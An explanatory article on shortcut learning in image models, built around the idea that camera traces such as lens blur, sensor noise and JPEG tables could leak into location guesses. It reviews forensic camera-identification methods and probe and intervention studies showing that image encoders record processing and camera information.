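# How image models use incidental cues: from camera traces to guesses about where a photo was taken

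## The camera example and the terms it needs

An image model is a program that takes a picture and returns a judgement about it, such as the name of an object, a diagnosis, a caption or a place. The model learns its rules from examples instead of having developers write them. It may learn to use properties of the picture that have nothing to do with its subject, such as how strongly the file was compressed, how much the camera sharpened it or how the lens blurred it. An *incidental cue* is a property like these, which the developers don't want the model to judge. A *camera trace* is an incidental cue that comes from the lens, the sensor or the camera's own image processing.

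Geolocation models, which use a photo's pixels to estimate where it was taken, are a common example. Suppose one brand's lenses blur images in a slightly distinctive way. The blur suggests the brand, and the brand is more common in some countries than in others, so the model's estimate shifts slightly towards those countries. This is a *chain of cues*, an inference in which a cue suggests an intermediate variable, which in turn suggests the answer. Here the intermediate variable is the brand, which does not appear in the output.

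The example circulates in online discussion. A forum comment gives it in this form, as something that a model might do, and names no model, no dataset and no experiment. It is an illustration, then, and not a report of a documented system. For a real model to behave this way, four premises have to hold:

- The camera leaves a trace in the pixels, and the trace survives until the picture reaches the model.
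- The model records the trace somewhere in its internal representation of the picture.
- The trace predicts location, because brands or devices are unevenly spread across countries.
- The model uses the trace when it produces its answer.

Each of these needs its own evidence. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, recovered the camera's maker from the internal representations of many image models at rates well above chance. That supports the premise about recording, but they measured the effect of such traces on classification and image retrieval, not on location. The link between brand and country could be checked with data such as *laion mobile*, a table of web photos on the data-sharing site Hugging Face that lists the maker and model of the device beside a country (an Apple iPad mini under Italy, a Samsung phone under the Netherlands).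 The listing alone does not show that brands cluster by country, but anyone could count whether they do. Whether a model uses the trace is probably the hardest to establish, and research on geolocation has not concentrated on it. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) notes that work in the field generally pursues accuracy and pays less attention to the visual cues behind a decision.

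### How an image model learns

A picture reaches the model as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings, called parameters, typically start out random. Training changes the parameters in small steps. At each step, the training program feeds in an image with a known label, computes the error between the model's output and the label, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many steps, the outputs mostly match the labels.

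*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes the weak point of this procedure in terms of functions. The developer wants a function *f* that gives every image *x* the right label, *y* = *f*(*x*), but cannot write *f* down. Training searches for an approximation, *f\**, that makes few errors on the training examples. Infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly, and the developer has only limited control over which one training finds. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass, a function that responds to grass has as small a training error as one that responds to cows.

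Before answering, the model condenses the picture into an *embedding*, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents the image in later steps. Pictures that the model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Training does not necessarily remove the differences between cameras, so two photos of the same dog from different cameras may have noticeably different embeddings. Many developers build their systems on someone else's encoder (a model that turns images into embeddings) and leave its parameters frozen. As Ramos and colleagues point out, freezing an encoder preserves any odd sensitivities it has.

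To check a model, developers usually shuffle a collection of images, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so they share its peculiarities, such as a single photographer or make of camera. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed. A test under changed conditions uses out-of-distribution data, meaning images that differ from the training images in some systematic way, such as scans from another hospital. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) gives an example made from unedited wildlife photos. In training, one of two similar-looking animals appears only against one background, say snow, and the other only against another, say grass. The test set contains photos with these pairings reversed, plus a held-back fifth of the photos with the original pairings. A model that relies on the background gets the reversed photos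 wrong.

Such a failure shows that the model's rule depended on something in the old conditions, but not what that something was. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) looked at CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions, on photos of animals in common and uncommon settings. CLIP models do worse on the uncommon settings, and the gap remained even after the experimenters removed the background, the most obvious explanation for it. Showing that a particular cue is responsible takes an *intervention test*, which changes that cue, keeps the rest of the picture fixed and measures the change in the output.

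### Four kinds of decision rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the point at which they stop working. In a toy experiment, they trained a small three-layer network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network had no trouble with new pictures laid out in the same way. When position no longer matched shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

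A rule based on an *uninformative* feature fails even on the training pictures. For example, "call it a star if there is a white pixel" fails because moons contain white pixels too. A rule based on *overfitting* features works on the training pictures but fails on new pictures of the same kind, as it would if it had memorised a stray speck in each training picture. A rule based on a *shortcut* feature, such as position in this example, works on the training pictures and similar test pictures but fails when conditions change. A rule based on the *intended* feature, shape, works in all these cases. The number of white pixels would have been another shortcut, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and no test with the original layout could have shown whether a rule used pixel count, position or shape.

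Overfitting is reliance on accidents of the training examples that do not recur in new data. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data drawn like the training data but fails under changed conditions. The ordinary test on held-back images therefore exposes overfitting but does not reveal shortcuts. Which shortcut a model takes depends on its design as well as its data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned the position rule.

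A shortcut relies on a *spurious correlation*, a link between cue and label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. In statistics, the phrase has an older meaning and covers any correlation without causation. In Bell and Wang's example, tidal range and the brightness of the night vary together because the phase of the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but a model might still predict tides from moonlight reasonably well. Few machine learning researchers use the causal meaning, which appeared in 12 of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed. More papers objected that a correlation fails to carry over to new data (126), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80) or is one a person would not use (53), and some raised several of these objections. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the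 subject, bases its formal definition on an attribute that does not predict the label and occurs with more than one label, as snow may appear behind both wolves and dogs.

### Snow, a road sign and a brand

The snow example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016), which describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Snow is clearly an incidental cue, but whether this rule is a shortcut or a case of overfitting depends on what the 20 photos represent. If they represent photos chosen in the same way, the rule is a shortcut, because test photos chosen that way would not expose it. If they represent wolf and husky photos in general, the perfect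 split by snow is a quirk of a tiny sample, and the rule looks like overfitting.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made the classifier bad to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken courses in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. The researchers then showed them the same photos, marking the regions that had counted towards each prediction. After that, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

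Unlike a camera trace, a road sign in a location photo is not an incidental cue. If the task is to say where a photo comes from, the model has to judge the whole scene, and a sign in Portuguese is good evidence. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that signage and written language helped both people and vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text). Such cues can still mislead, because whether a cue is incidental is separate from whether it is reliable. In the experiments of *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025), added cultural cues such as flags drew models' answers towards the wrong country, and the less accurate a model was, the more its errors drifted towards the country of the planted cue. Even when a flag belongs to the scene, a rule like "name the country whose flag is in view"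 can fail as a shortcut does, for example outside an embassy.

The camera's brand is the hardest of the three. It is no part of the scene, most people would not think of it, and it does not cause the location. On those grounds a reviewer could dismiss it at once. Whether the link holds in use is another matter, and there is no answer until someone specifies the photos that the model will meet:

- If every brand sold equally well everywhere, brand would be uninformative.
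- If a training set happened to include three photos from a small country, all from one make of camera, a rule that tied the make to the country would be overfitting. It would fail on the next few photos from the same source.
- If a single company had supplied all the photos of a region and shot them with its own equipment, the rule would pass any test on that company's photos and fail on a tourist's. That is a shortcut.
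- If the rule reflected real differences in what people own, it could go on helping for as long as those differences lasted, by an amount that depends on how uneven they are.

Even in the last case, brand might not count as an intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A developer who wants the location by any means may welcome the extra information, but one who wants a model to infer the location from the landscape will not.

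Geirhos and colleagues describe a real chain with this structure. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token in the scan, and then predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate, making little use of the lungs.

### The tank story

The best-known story about an incidental cue is probably not true. In the usual version, army researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly, but somebody then notices that it has learned to recognise the weather, because all the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the photos without them on sunny days.

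In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern collected versions of the story going back to 1992 and looked for a primary source, but found none. The citations led only to other retellings. The versions disagree on most details. They set the events in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the incidental cue is cloud, shadow, the time of day or a difference in film development.

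Gwern's candidate for the origin of the tank story is a suggestion that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin made from the audience at a talk, and that later retellings turned into a finding. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled the talk, given about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had suggested afterwards that the pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no sign that anyone confirmed this. The talk may have been about work that Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published in 1964. Their method included a step that removes absolute brightness from the image, which makes Fredkin's suggestion doubtful for that system at least.

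The retellings also mix up overfitting and shortcuts. In some, the network fails on more photos of the same kind, which would be overfitting. In others, it passes that test but fails on a new set that the Pentagon commissions, which would be a shortcut. Retellings have started to distort the husky experiment too. Gwern quotes a 2017 article that describes the deliberately bad classifier as a network that went wrong by itself.

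An account by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, which Gwern also quotes, is stronger evidence. Dietterich's project trained a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time. Each box held a single class, and the alcohol formed different bubbles on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an attribution map, a picture that marks which pixels influenced the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. This is a recollection, not a controlled experiment, but it comes from the person responsible, explains how the cue got into the data, and includes a check on what the model used. The camera example has none of these and, like Fredkin's remark, is reasonable but untested.

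Gwern doubts that a modern network would mistakenly rely on the weather. Developers now routinely standardise pixel values and vary brightness, colour and compression during training, and a single shortcut is less likely to work across large collections of photos from many sources. This argument is persuasive for overall brightness, but less so for finer traces, since Ramos and colleagues could recover the camera's maker from recent encoders. Models trained on very large collections also still learn spurious correlations. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models, some of them due to spurious visual correlations, although CLIP was more robust to these than simple linear classifiers were, and its larger versions were more robust than the small ones.

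## What a camera leaves in a picture

The first premise of the camera example is that the camera leaves a trace in the pixels and that the trace survives until the picture reaches the model. Forensic analysts, who try to establish where a photo came from, have found many such traces, so there is little doubt that cameras leave them. Whether a trace survives depends largely on how much a developer shrinks the picture beforehand.

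*Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods* (Fridrich, 2009) describes the steps most cameras share, each of which can leave a trace in the picture. The lens projects light onto the sensor, a grid of pixels that each turn light into an electric charge. The camera amplifies each charge and converts it into a number. Most sensors cannot register colour, so a filter over each pixel lets through only red, green or blue light, and software fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels (demosaicking). The camera then adjusts colour and brightness, may sharpen the picture or reduce its noise, and usually saves it as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards fine detail.

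### The lens

No lens gathers the light from one point of a scene into exactly one point of the image. It spreads the light over a small patch, and the shape of that patch is the *point spread function*, or PSF. The shape changes across the frame and differs between colours. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Lens Blur Fields*, describe the blurred picture with a formula that, for a fixed focus setting and distance, comes to

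*I*(*x*, *c*) = ∫ PSF(*x*, *c*, *u*) · *S*(*x* − *u*, *c*) d*u*

*S* is the sharp picture a perfect lens would produce, *x* is a position on the sensor, *c* is a colour and *u* is a displacement from *x*. The formula adds up the light from around *x*, weighted by the PSF. If the PSF were the same everywhere, this would be an ordinary convolution, the operation that the blur tool in photo software uses.

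Lenses leave three other well-known traces. Glass bends each colour by a different amount, so the colour channels are magnified slightly differently and edges get green or purple fringes (chromatic aberration). Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, explain that a common correction lines up red and blue but leaves the green channel slightly shrunk towards the centre. Lenses also tend to darken the corners of the frame (vignetting) and bend straight lines (radial distortion).

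Many cameras now correct these flaws in software. Fringes vary strongly between devices and are practically invisible on many high-end lenses. But a correction can leave its own trace, because to straighten bent lines the camera has to warp the whole picture by an amount that depends on the lens and the zoom setting.

Blur may differ even between two phones of the same model. Lin and colleagues measured this with a *lens blur field*, a small neural network that gives a particular camera's PSF for any position, colour and focus setting. They mounted each phone 37 cm from a large monitor and photographed known patterns at a range of focus settings, using raw sensor data without the camera's usual processing. They then trained the network until the patterns, blurred with its PSFs, matched the photos.

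The experimenters tested two iPhone 12 Pros and two iPhone 14 Pros. They measured each phone four times without moving it and four times after taking it off its stand and putting it back. Results for the same phone varied a little, but significantly less than results for two phones of the same model.

So individual phones can have measurably different blur, at least under these conditions. Identifying a phone from an ordinary photo would be much harder, because nobody knows the sharp picture *S* and an analyst would have to separate the lens's blur from soft edges in the scene, missed focus and a shaky hand. Lin and colleagues leave to future work both blur estimation in such uncontrolled settings and the question of how distinct the differences are across more devices, which two phones per model are too few to answer.

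The point spread functions of the iPhone 12 Pro and the iPhone 14 Pro differ considerably, although Apple makes both phones. A network that inferred the brand from blur would therefore probably have to learn several patterns for each brand.

### The sensor's fingerprint

The pixels of a sensor differ slightly in size, and the silicon is not perfectly uniform. Some pixels therefore always give slightly higher readings than their neighbours under the same light. Forensic analysts refer to this as photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) and describe it with a simple model:

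*I* = *I*₀ + *I*₀·*K* + noise

*I* is the recorded picture, *I*₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would have recorded, and *K* is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, that stays nearly constant over the sensor's life. If *K* is 0.01 at some pixel, that pixel's recorded value is 1% too high. Because *K* multiplies the light, the trace is weak in dark areas. It disappears in overexposed areas, where every pixel has reached its maximum value.

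Fridrich derives this formula from a fuller model of the camera. If *Y* is the light that falls on a pixel, the sensor registers (1 + *K*)·*Y* plus noise. The camera then multiplies this value by a gain and raises it to a power γ, typically about 0.45, so that the picture looks right on a screen. For small *K*, (1 + *K*)ᵞ is approximately 1 + γ*K*, so the output is still the ideal picture plus a small multiple of itself, and γ can be absorbed into *K*.

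The pattern is usually very faint. Fridrich averaged 120 evenly lit, mid-grey pictures from a Canon G2 and found a variance of 0.5 between pixels. That is a typical deviation of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 255, far too little for anyone to see. To find such a pattern in a photo, an analyst works in four steps:

1. Collect photos from the camera. Fridrich recommends 20 to 50 ordinary ones, or about half as many out-of-focus shots of a bright, cloudy sky. Run a noise-removal filter *F* on each and subtract the result from the original. This leaves a residual, *W* = *I* − *F*(*I*), in which most of the scene is gone and the fingerprint is easier to detect.
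2. Combine the residuals into an estimate of the fingerprint, K̂ = Σ*W*·*I* / Σ*I*², pixel by pixel. This is an average that gives more weight to bright pixels, where the pattern is stronger. Random noise tends to cancel out, while the fixed pattern remains.
3. Remove whatever other cameras share, such as regular patterns from demosaicking and JPEG compression. Subtracting the average of each row and column removes much of it.
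4. Take the photo of unknown origin, compute its residual, and correlate it with K̂·*I* at every shift that cropping could have caused. If the photo came from this camera, the correlation has a sharp peak at one shift.

The usual score is the peak-to-correlation energy, which is the squared height of the correlation peak divided by the average squared correlation elsewhere. Analysts generally accept a match when the score is above 60. At a score of 60, the peak is almost eight times as high as the typical background value.

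Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2005) reported the first results in *Determining digital image origin using sensor imperfections*. They assigned several thousand images to nine cameras without a mistake, although two of the cameras were the same model. They also reported that identification remained reliable after JPEG compression and resizing. Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009), in *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, then tested identification on more than a million images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models.

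*Sensor Fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2022) reports the results of the large test for uncropped photos. At the threshold of 60, the method matched 97.62% of photos to the right camera, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4 in 100,000. That rate is very low for checking one suspect's camera, but a search comparing each photo with all 6,896 cameras would produce about one false match for every six photos.

Newer cameras may also be harder to identify. Matching works only if each pixel of the photo lines up with the same pixel of the fingerprint, but correcting lens distortion moves pixels. High dynamic range photography also moves them, since a phone merges several exposures and may shift each part of the picture differently. An analyst can search for the right shifts, but Kirchner says that the manufacturers' exact corrections are mostly unknown. Modern image enhancement can also add patterns that several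 devices share, which could produce false matches. *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020) examines this possibility.

### Model or single device

The sensor fingerprint, *K*, is the strongest trace for forensic work but not very useful for the camera example. It comes from accidents of manufacture, so it differs even between two phones from the same production line. An analyst who has a phone's fingerprint on file can tell whether that phone took a photo, but *K* contains no mark of the maker, so it does not reveal the brand of an unknown phone. A network that used *K* would have to learn every device separately.

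Guessing a camera's brand requires traces that many devices share, and these come mainly from design and software. Cameras of one model usually have the same lens design, colour filters and demosaicking method, and apply similar sharpening and noise reduction. Some of the patterns that an analyst removes in the third step above are therefore useful for identifying the brand. Fridrich notes that the row and column averages can help assign a fingerprint to a model or brand.

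JPEG compression is another source of shared traces. The camera divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. A *quantisation table* sets how coarsely to round, and manufacturers choose their own tables. *Digital Camera Source Identification Through JPEG Quantisation* reports a test on over 5,000 photos from 27 models by 10 brands. The tables were effective at separating one series of models from another. Resaving a photo weakened this evidence but did not always destroy it.

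An analyst can read the table from the file, but an image model normally receives only the decoded pixels, which the table affects indirectly through rounding.

If each camera in a dataset photographed different scenes, a classifier trained to recognise camera models can do well by recognising the scenes instead. Researchers have to guard against this, and a fair test has all the cameras photograph the same scenes.

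### Colour fringes as a shortcut

Neural networks can pick up lens traces without anyone intending it. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photos. They cut a square patch and one of its eight neighbours out of a photo, and trained the network to predict which of the eight positions the second patch came from. They hoped the network would have to recognise, say, a cat's ear and face to place one above the other.

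The researchers expected the network to find some shortcuts. A line or texture that runs from one patch into the next can reveal their relative position, so the researchers left a gap of about half a patch between the two and moved each patch by up to 7 pixels at random. Even with these precautions, the network matched some patches with others from the same position in the frame, whatever the patches showed.

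The cause was chromatic aberration. The green channel shrinks towards the centre of the image, so the direction and width of a colour fringe depend on where the patch lies relative to the lens. The cues form a chain, as in the camera example. A network can use the fringes to locate both patches in the frame, and their relative position is then trivial to work out.

To check, the researchers trained another network to predict a patch's position in the frame directly. It was not very accurate overall, but on the best 10% of images its average error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. That comparison probably overstates the network's ability, since even a poor predictor does better on its best images. More tellingly, the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321 when they removed the colour differences between green and magenta, which eliminated most of the apparent advantage.

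To remove this trace, the program treats each pixel's colour as a vector of red, green and blue values and subtracts the part along the direction (−1, 2, −1), which runs from magenta to green. Doersch and colleagues also tried replacing two of the three colour channels with noise, which worked about as well. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, preferred a gentler method that blurs the colour information and leaves the brightness sharp.

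Van Hoorick and Vondrick later studied lens traces directly. They collected around 700,000 uncropped, high-resolution photos from Flickr and trained a network to predict which of 16 grid positions a 96-by-96-pixel patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. It did best on detailed patches, which often had visible fringes, and badly on blurry or smooth ones.

They then combined this network with a second one, which received the whole picture as a thumbnail of 224 by 149 pixels, and trained the system to detect whether a photo had been cropped. The combined system was right on 86% of test photos, the thumbnail network alone on 79% and the patch network alone on 77%. Sixteen people who judged 100 of the photos were right on 67%. Some of the systems' accuracy came from the content of the photos rather than the lens, since a face cut in half is also a good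 sign of cropping. On photos of plain texture, where such hints are rare, the patch network still reached 67%, while the thumbnail network fell to 54%, close to guessing.

The strongest evidence comes from a test on 3,500 of the photos. When the experimenters shrank the green channel slightly towards the centre before any cropping, as a real lens would, the patch network became considerably better at locating patches. Artificially darkening the corners also helped it, but did not noticeably improve crop detection. The network had evidently learned to use both traces.

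Both studies are about a patch's position in the frame, not the camera's identity. They show that a network can learn to use a faint optical trace even when its developers tried to prevent shortcuts.

### What survives resizing

Most of the forensic results depend on fine detail that many image models never receive. A common input width is 224 pixels, while a phone photo may be 4,000 pixels wide. Shrinking the photo to that width merges each block of about 18 by 18 pixels into one. The table shows what happens to several traces if the resizing program averages the pixels in each block. The sensor figure assumes a pattern as strong as the Canon G2's, and the other starting sizes are only examples.

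| Trace | In a photo 4,000 pixels wide | At a width of 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Colour fringe | 1 pixel wide | 0.06 pixel wide |
| JPEG block | 8 pixels wide | 0.45 pixel wide |
| Sensor pattern | 0.7 brightness levels | about 0.04 brightness levels |
| Bend from radial distortion | 40 pixels | 2.2 pixels |
| Darkened corner | 20% darker | 20% darker |

Shrinking a photo weakens the sensor pattern more than the other camera traces, because high and low pixels largely cancel each other out. The remaining pattern is much smaller than one step of brightness. Forensic analysts can still match moderately shrunken photos to a camera, because they have the camera's fingerprint to search for and can enlarge the photo to align the two.

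At a sharp edge between black and white, a fringe of 0.06 pixel changes one colour channel of one pixel by about 6% of the full range, or 14 levels out of 255. At an ordinary edge the change might be 2 or 3 levels, which is hard to distinguish from the scene's own colours. A network could in principle combine these small changes over many edges.

The thumbnail network in *Dissecting Image Crops* did not respond when the experimenters exaggerated the fringes. This suggests that fringes matter little at that size, although the network had been trained to detect cropping and had easier cues available. The 2015 network by Doersch and colleagues used larger pictures, resized to at most 450,000 pixels in total, or about 775 by 580 for a typical shape. At that size, a one-pixel fringe from a 4,000-pixel-wide photo would be about 0.2 pixel wide. Van Hoorick and Vondrick cut their patches from still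 larger versions, 1,024 to 2,048 pixels wide, where the same fringe would be about a quarter to half a pixel wide.

Traces that extend over the whole frame survive shrinking better. In a smaller copy of a photo, the corners are still as dark, lines are still bent by the same proportion of the width, and the camera's general treatment of colour and contrast is preserved. But cameras often correct dark corners and bent lines, and cropping can remove them. Developers also commonly vary brightness and colour during training, which makes the camera's treatment of colour and contrast less useful to a network. In a small input, the overall look of the picture is therefore probably the most likely source of information about the brand, rather than the lens blur of the original example.

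## Image encoders that record the camera

Most image models never had the task of identifying a camera. The second premise of the camera example is that they record its trace anyway. Ramos and colleagues tested this on 47 ready-made encoders from three families, which differ in how their developers trained them:

- *Contrastive vision-language* encoders (24 of the 47), such as CLIP and SigLIP, learned to match pictures with captions.
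- *Supervised* encoders (11) learned to predict the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted by what they show.
- *Self-supervised* encoders (12), such as DINOv2, learned without labels or captions, largely by giving similar embeddings to differently altered copies of one picture.

### The linear probe

Nobody can look at an embedding and see which of its numbers, if any, depend on the camera. Researchers therefore use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train on embeddings to see whether these contain a given piece of information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits work by Alain and Bengio from 2017 with establishing the method. For an embedding *z*, the probe gives each possible camera maker *m* a score,

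*s*(*m*) = *w*ₘ · *z* + *b*ₘ

and picks the maker with the highest score. The weights *w*ₘ set how much each number in the embedding counts for or against that maker, and *b*ₘ is a constant. Training adjusts only the weights and constants, while the encoder stays frozen.

The probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can do little analysis. If it identifies the camera makers of new photos more often than chance, the embedding must already contain that information in an accessible form. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because it may be in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

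Ramos and colleagues first recompressed, sharpened or resized photos and trained probes to identify the setting used. They chose the settings at random, so the content of a photo could not have helped. On ImageNet, probes trained on the best contrastive vision-language encoders identified more than 80% of the settings in each test. Guessing would have given 17% for compression, which had six settings, and 33% for sharpening and resizing, which had three each.

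### Recovering the maker

Researchers cannot assign cameras to existing photos at random, so the test for camera traces needed more precautions. The researchers collected *FlickrExif*, a set of 356,459 Flickr photos from 2000 to 2024 whose files still list the camera and its settings. They took at most ten photos per photographer per month. They trained the probe for makers on equal numbers of photos from nine companies' cameras, including Apple, Canon and Sony. They kept each photographer's photos in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe could have used a photographer's favourite subjects to predict the maker.

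The researchers masked the central 95% of each photo to stop the probe from recognising scenes instead of cameras, which is also a risk in forensic tests. This left only a thin border, about 3 pixels wide on a picture 224 pixels wide if the percentage refers to area. With this much masked, the encoders could no longer classify ImageNet photos successfully.

Even so, the probe identified the right camera maker for more than 20% of the photos with every contrastive vision-language encoder, and for more than 30% with some of them. Chance was 11%. The probe's accuracy was below 20% with some supervised encoders and did not exceed 30% with any self-supervised encoder.

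These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. For the version published at the ICCV conference in 2025, Ramos and colleagues masked 90% of each photo and then cropped it, using sizes that varied between encoders. The mask left only the edges visible and cropping cut edges away, so the encoders probably received less of each photo than intended, and unequal amounts. The corrected procedure crops every photo to the same size and then masks 95%, which the researchers describe as equivalent to the old 90%. They had originally reported that SigLIP, the self-supervised encoders and most of the supervised ones recovered much less about the camera than the rest. In the corrected results, the gaps between families are narrower, and encoders of every family are well above chance.

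So some information about the camera's maker survives even when a photo is shrunk to the small size that encoders receive. The probe was only 30% accurate, but only the border of each photo was visible. Accuracy was higher on whole photos, though part of that gain probably came from their content, so it is unclear how much an encoder records about the camera's maker when a photo is unmasked.

The probe may also have relied on the age of the photos rather than the maker's lenses or software. Most of the Kodak photos are probably older than most of the Apple ones, and older cameras produced smaller, noisier files. A probe that separated old photos from new ones would therefore identify makers better than chance.

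Ramos and colleagues also tested how much the type of camera, smartphone or other, affects which photos lie close together in an embedding. In one large CLIP encoder, 70% of a photo's ten nearest neighbours were taken with the same type of camera. The figure was 59% for one version of SigLIP, 54% for a DINOv2 encoder and 53% for a supervised one. An encoder that ignored the camera would score about 50% if both types were equally common. But the researchers did not mask these photos, and people photograph different things with phones, so some of the clustering may reflect content.

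### Present or used

Even a perfect probe would show only that the embedding contains information about the camera. The model may not use that information when it produces an answer.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed the difference with language models trained to decide whether one sentence followed from another. For one version of the task, the researchers kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. The probe was right 82.8% of the time on one model, compared with 82.9% when the same kind of model had trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word representations that the models started with. But in a further experiment with artificial data, models recorded a property that the researchers had added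 as random noise.

Image encoders can also hold information that accounts for little of the variation in their embeddings. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compared encoders of different sizes within one family. The tested properties accounted for a smaller share of the variation in the larger encoders' embeddings, yet probes recovered them better from those encoders. A probe can therefore score highly on a property that has little effect on how similar two photos' embeddings are.

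The probe results on makers show presence. Evidence of influence has to come from intervention tests.

### Five ways to compress a training set

Ramos and colleagues tested influence with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a photo the most common label among the labelled photos closest to it. The classifier has no parameters of its own to train, so its mistakes reflect the distances between embeddings. Suppose that the test photo shows a dog and has JPEG setting A, and that B is a different setting. The researchers then processed the labelled photos in five ways:

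| Set-up | Labelled photos of dogs | Other labelled photos | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | A | A | Baseline |
| All-diff | B | B | Usually slightly lower |
| Uniform | Random setting | Random setting | Usually slightly lower |
| Pos-same | A | B | Higher in sensitive encoders |
| Neg-same | B | A | Lower in sensitive encoders |

A simplified formula explains the pattern. Let the similarity between two photos be *c* + *t*, where *c* depends on their content and *t* is a bonus that applies only if they have the same setting. Every labelled photo gets the bonus in the all-same set-up and none does in the all-diff set-up, so the ranking is the same in both. In the neg-same set-up only the wrong photos get it, so a cat outranks a dog whose content similarity is higher by less than *t*.

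Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. The interpolation method, which fills in pixels when a picture is resized, mostly made no difference. Contrastive vision-language encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least. For one photo the researchers chose as an illustration, four of the ten nearest neighbours showed the right kind of object at baseline, compared with eight in the pos-same set-up and two in the neg-same.

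This was an intervention test, so the results show influence. Ramos and colleagues call the pos-same and neg-same set-ups extreme, and they are artificial, since each test photo needs its own version of the labelled set. But an ordinary robustness test, which degrades only the test photos, resembles the all-diff set-up and could easily miss an effect that depends on which settings go with which content.

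### The same scene on two cameras

Unlike compression, a camera's lens and sensor are not easy to change after a photo is taken, so the researchers took their own photos. Their *PairCams* set has 730 pairs, each showing the same object or scene from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Almost all the phones date from 2018 or later, and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier. The photographers used automatic settings and no flash.

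The task was retrieval. The encoder's embedding of a phone photo of a chair, for example, should be closer to that of the older camera's photo of the same chair than to that of any photo of something else. The researchers ran the test twice, once with wrong candidates from older cameras, like the right answer, and once with wrong candidates from phones, like the query.

Every encoder ranked the right photo first for a smaller share of queries when the wrong candidates shared the query's camera type. For some encoders, this share (recall@1) fell from nearly 1 to below 0.85, so more than 15 in 100 searches returned a different scene because it came from the same type of camera. Contrastive vision-language encoders again had the largest drops.

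This is the paper's strongest evidence that camera traces influence a model's output, because the scenes were the same in both conditions. But the test compared very different cameras. A recent phone and a camera from 2008 differ in resolution, noise, sharpening and depth of focus, whereas two current phones from rival brands may be much more alike. Ramos and colleagues did not use the retrieval test to compare brands.

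### Why some encoders record more

Ramos and colleagues suspected that weak *augmentation* was responsible. Augmentation means altering training pictures at random, for example by blurring them or shifting their colours, while keeping the correct output the same. If an encoder has to give a sharp picture and its blurred copy similar embeddings, recording the sharpness increases its training error. The developers of DINOv2 used a lot of augmentation. Contrastive vision-language encoders usually train with little, so their training does little to prevent them from recording such details.

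To check, the researchers trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without augmentation (random blurring, colour shifts and conversion to grey), both from scratch and starting from an existing model. Augmentation greatly reduced the probe's accuracy on processing settings and the influence of those settings on classification. It also made camera information harder to recover, but this effect was smaller and less consistent. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP records less about compression than other encoders in its family, even though its developers didn't use heavy augmentation either.

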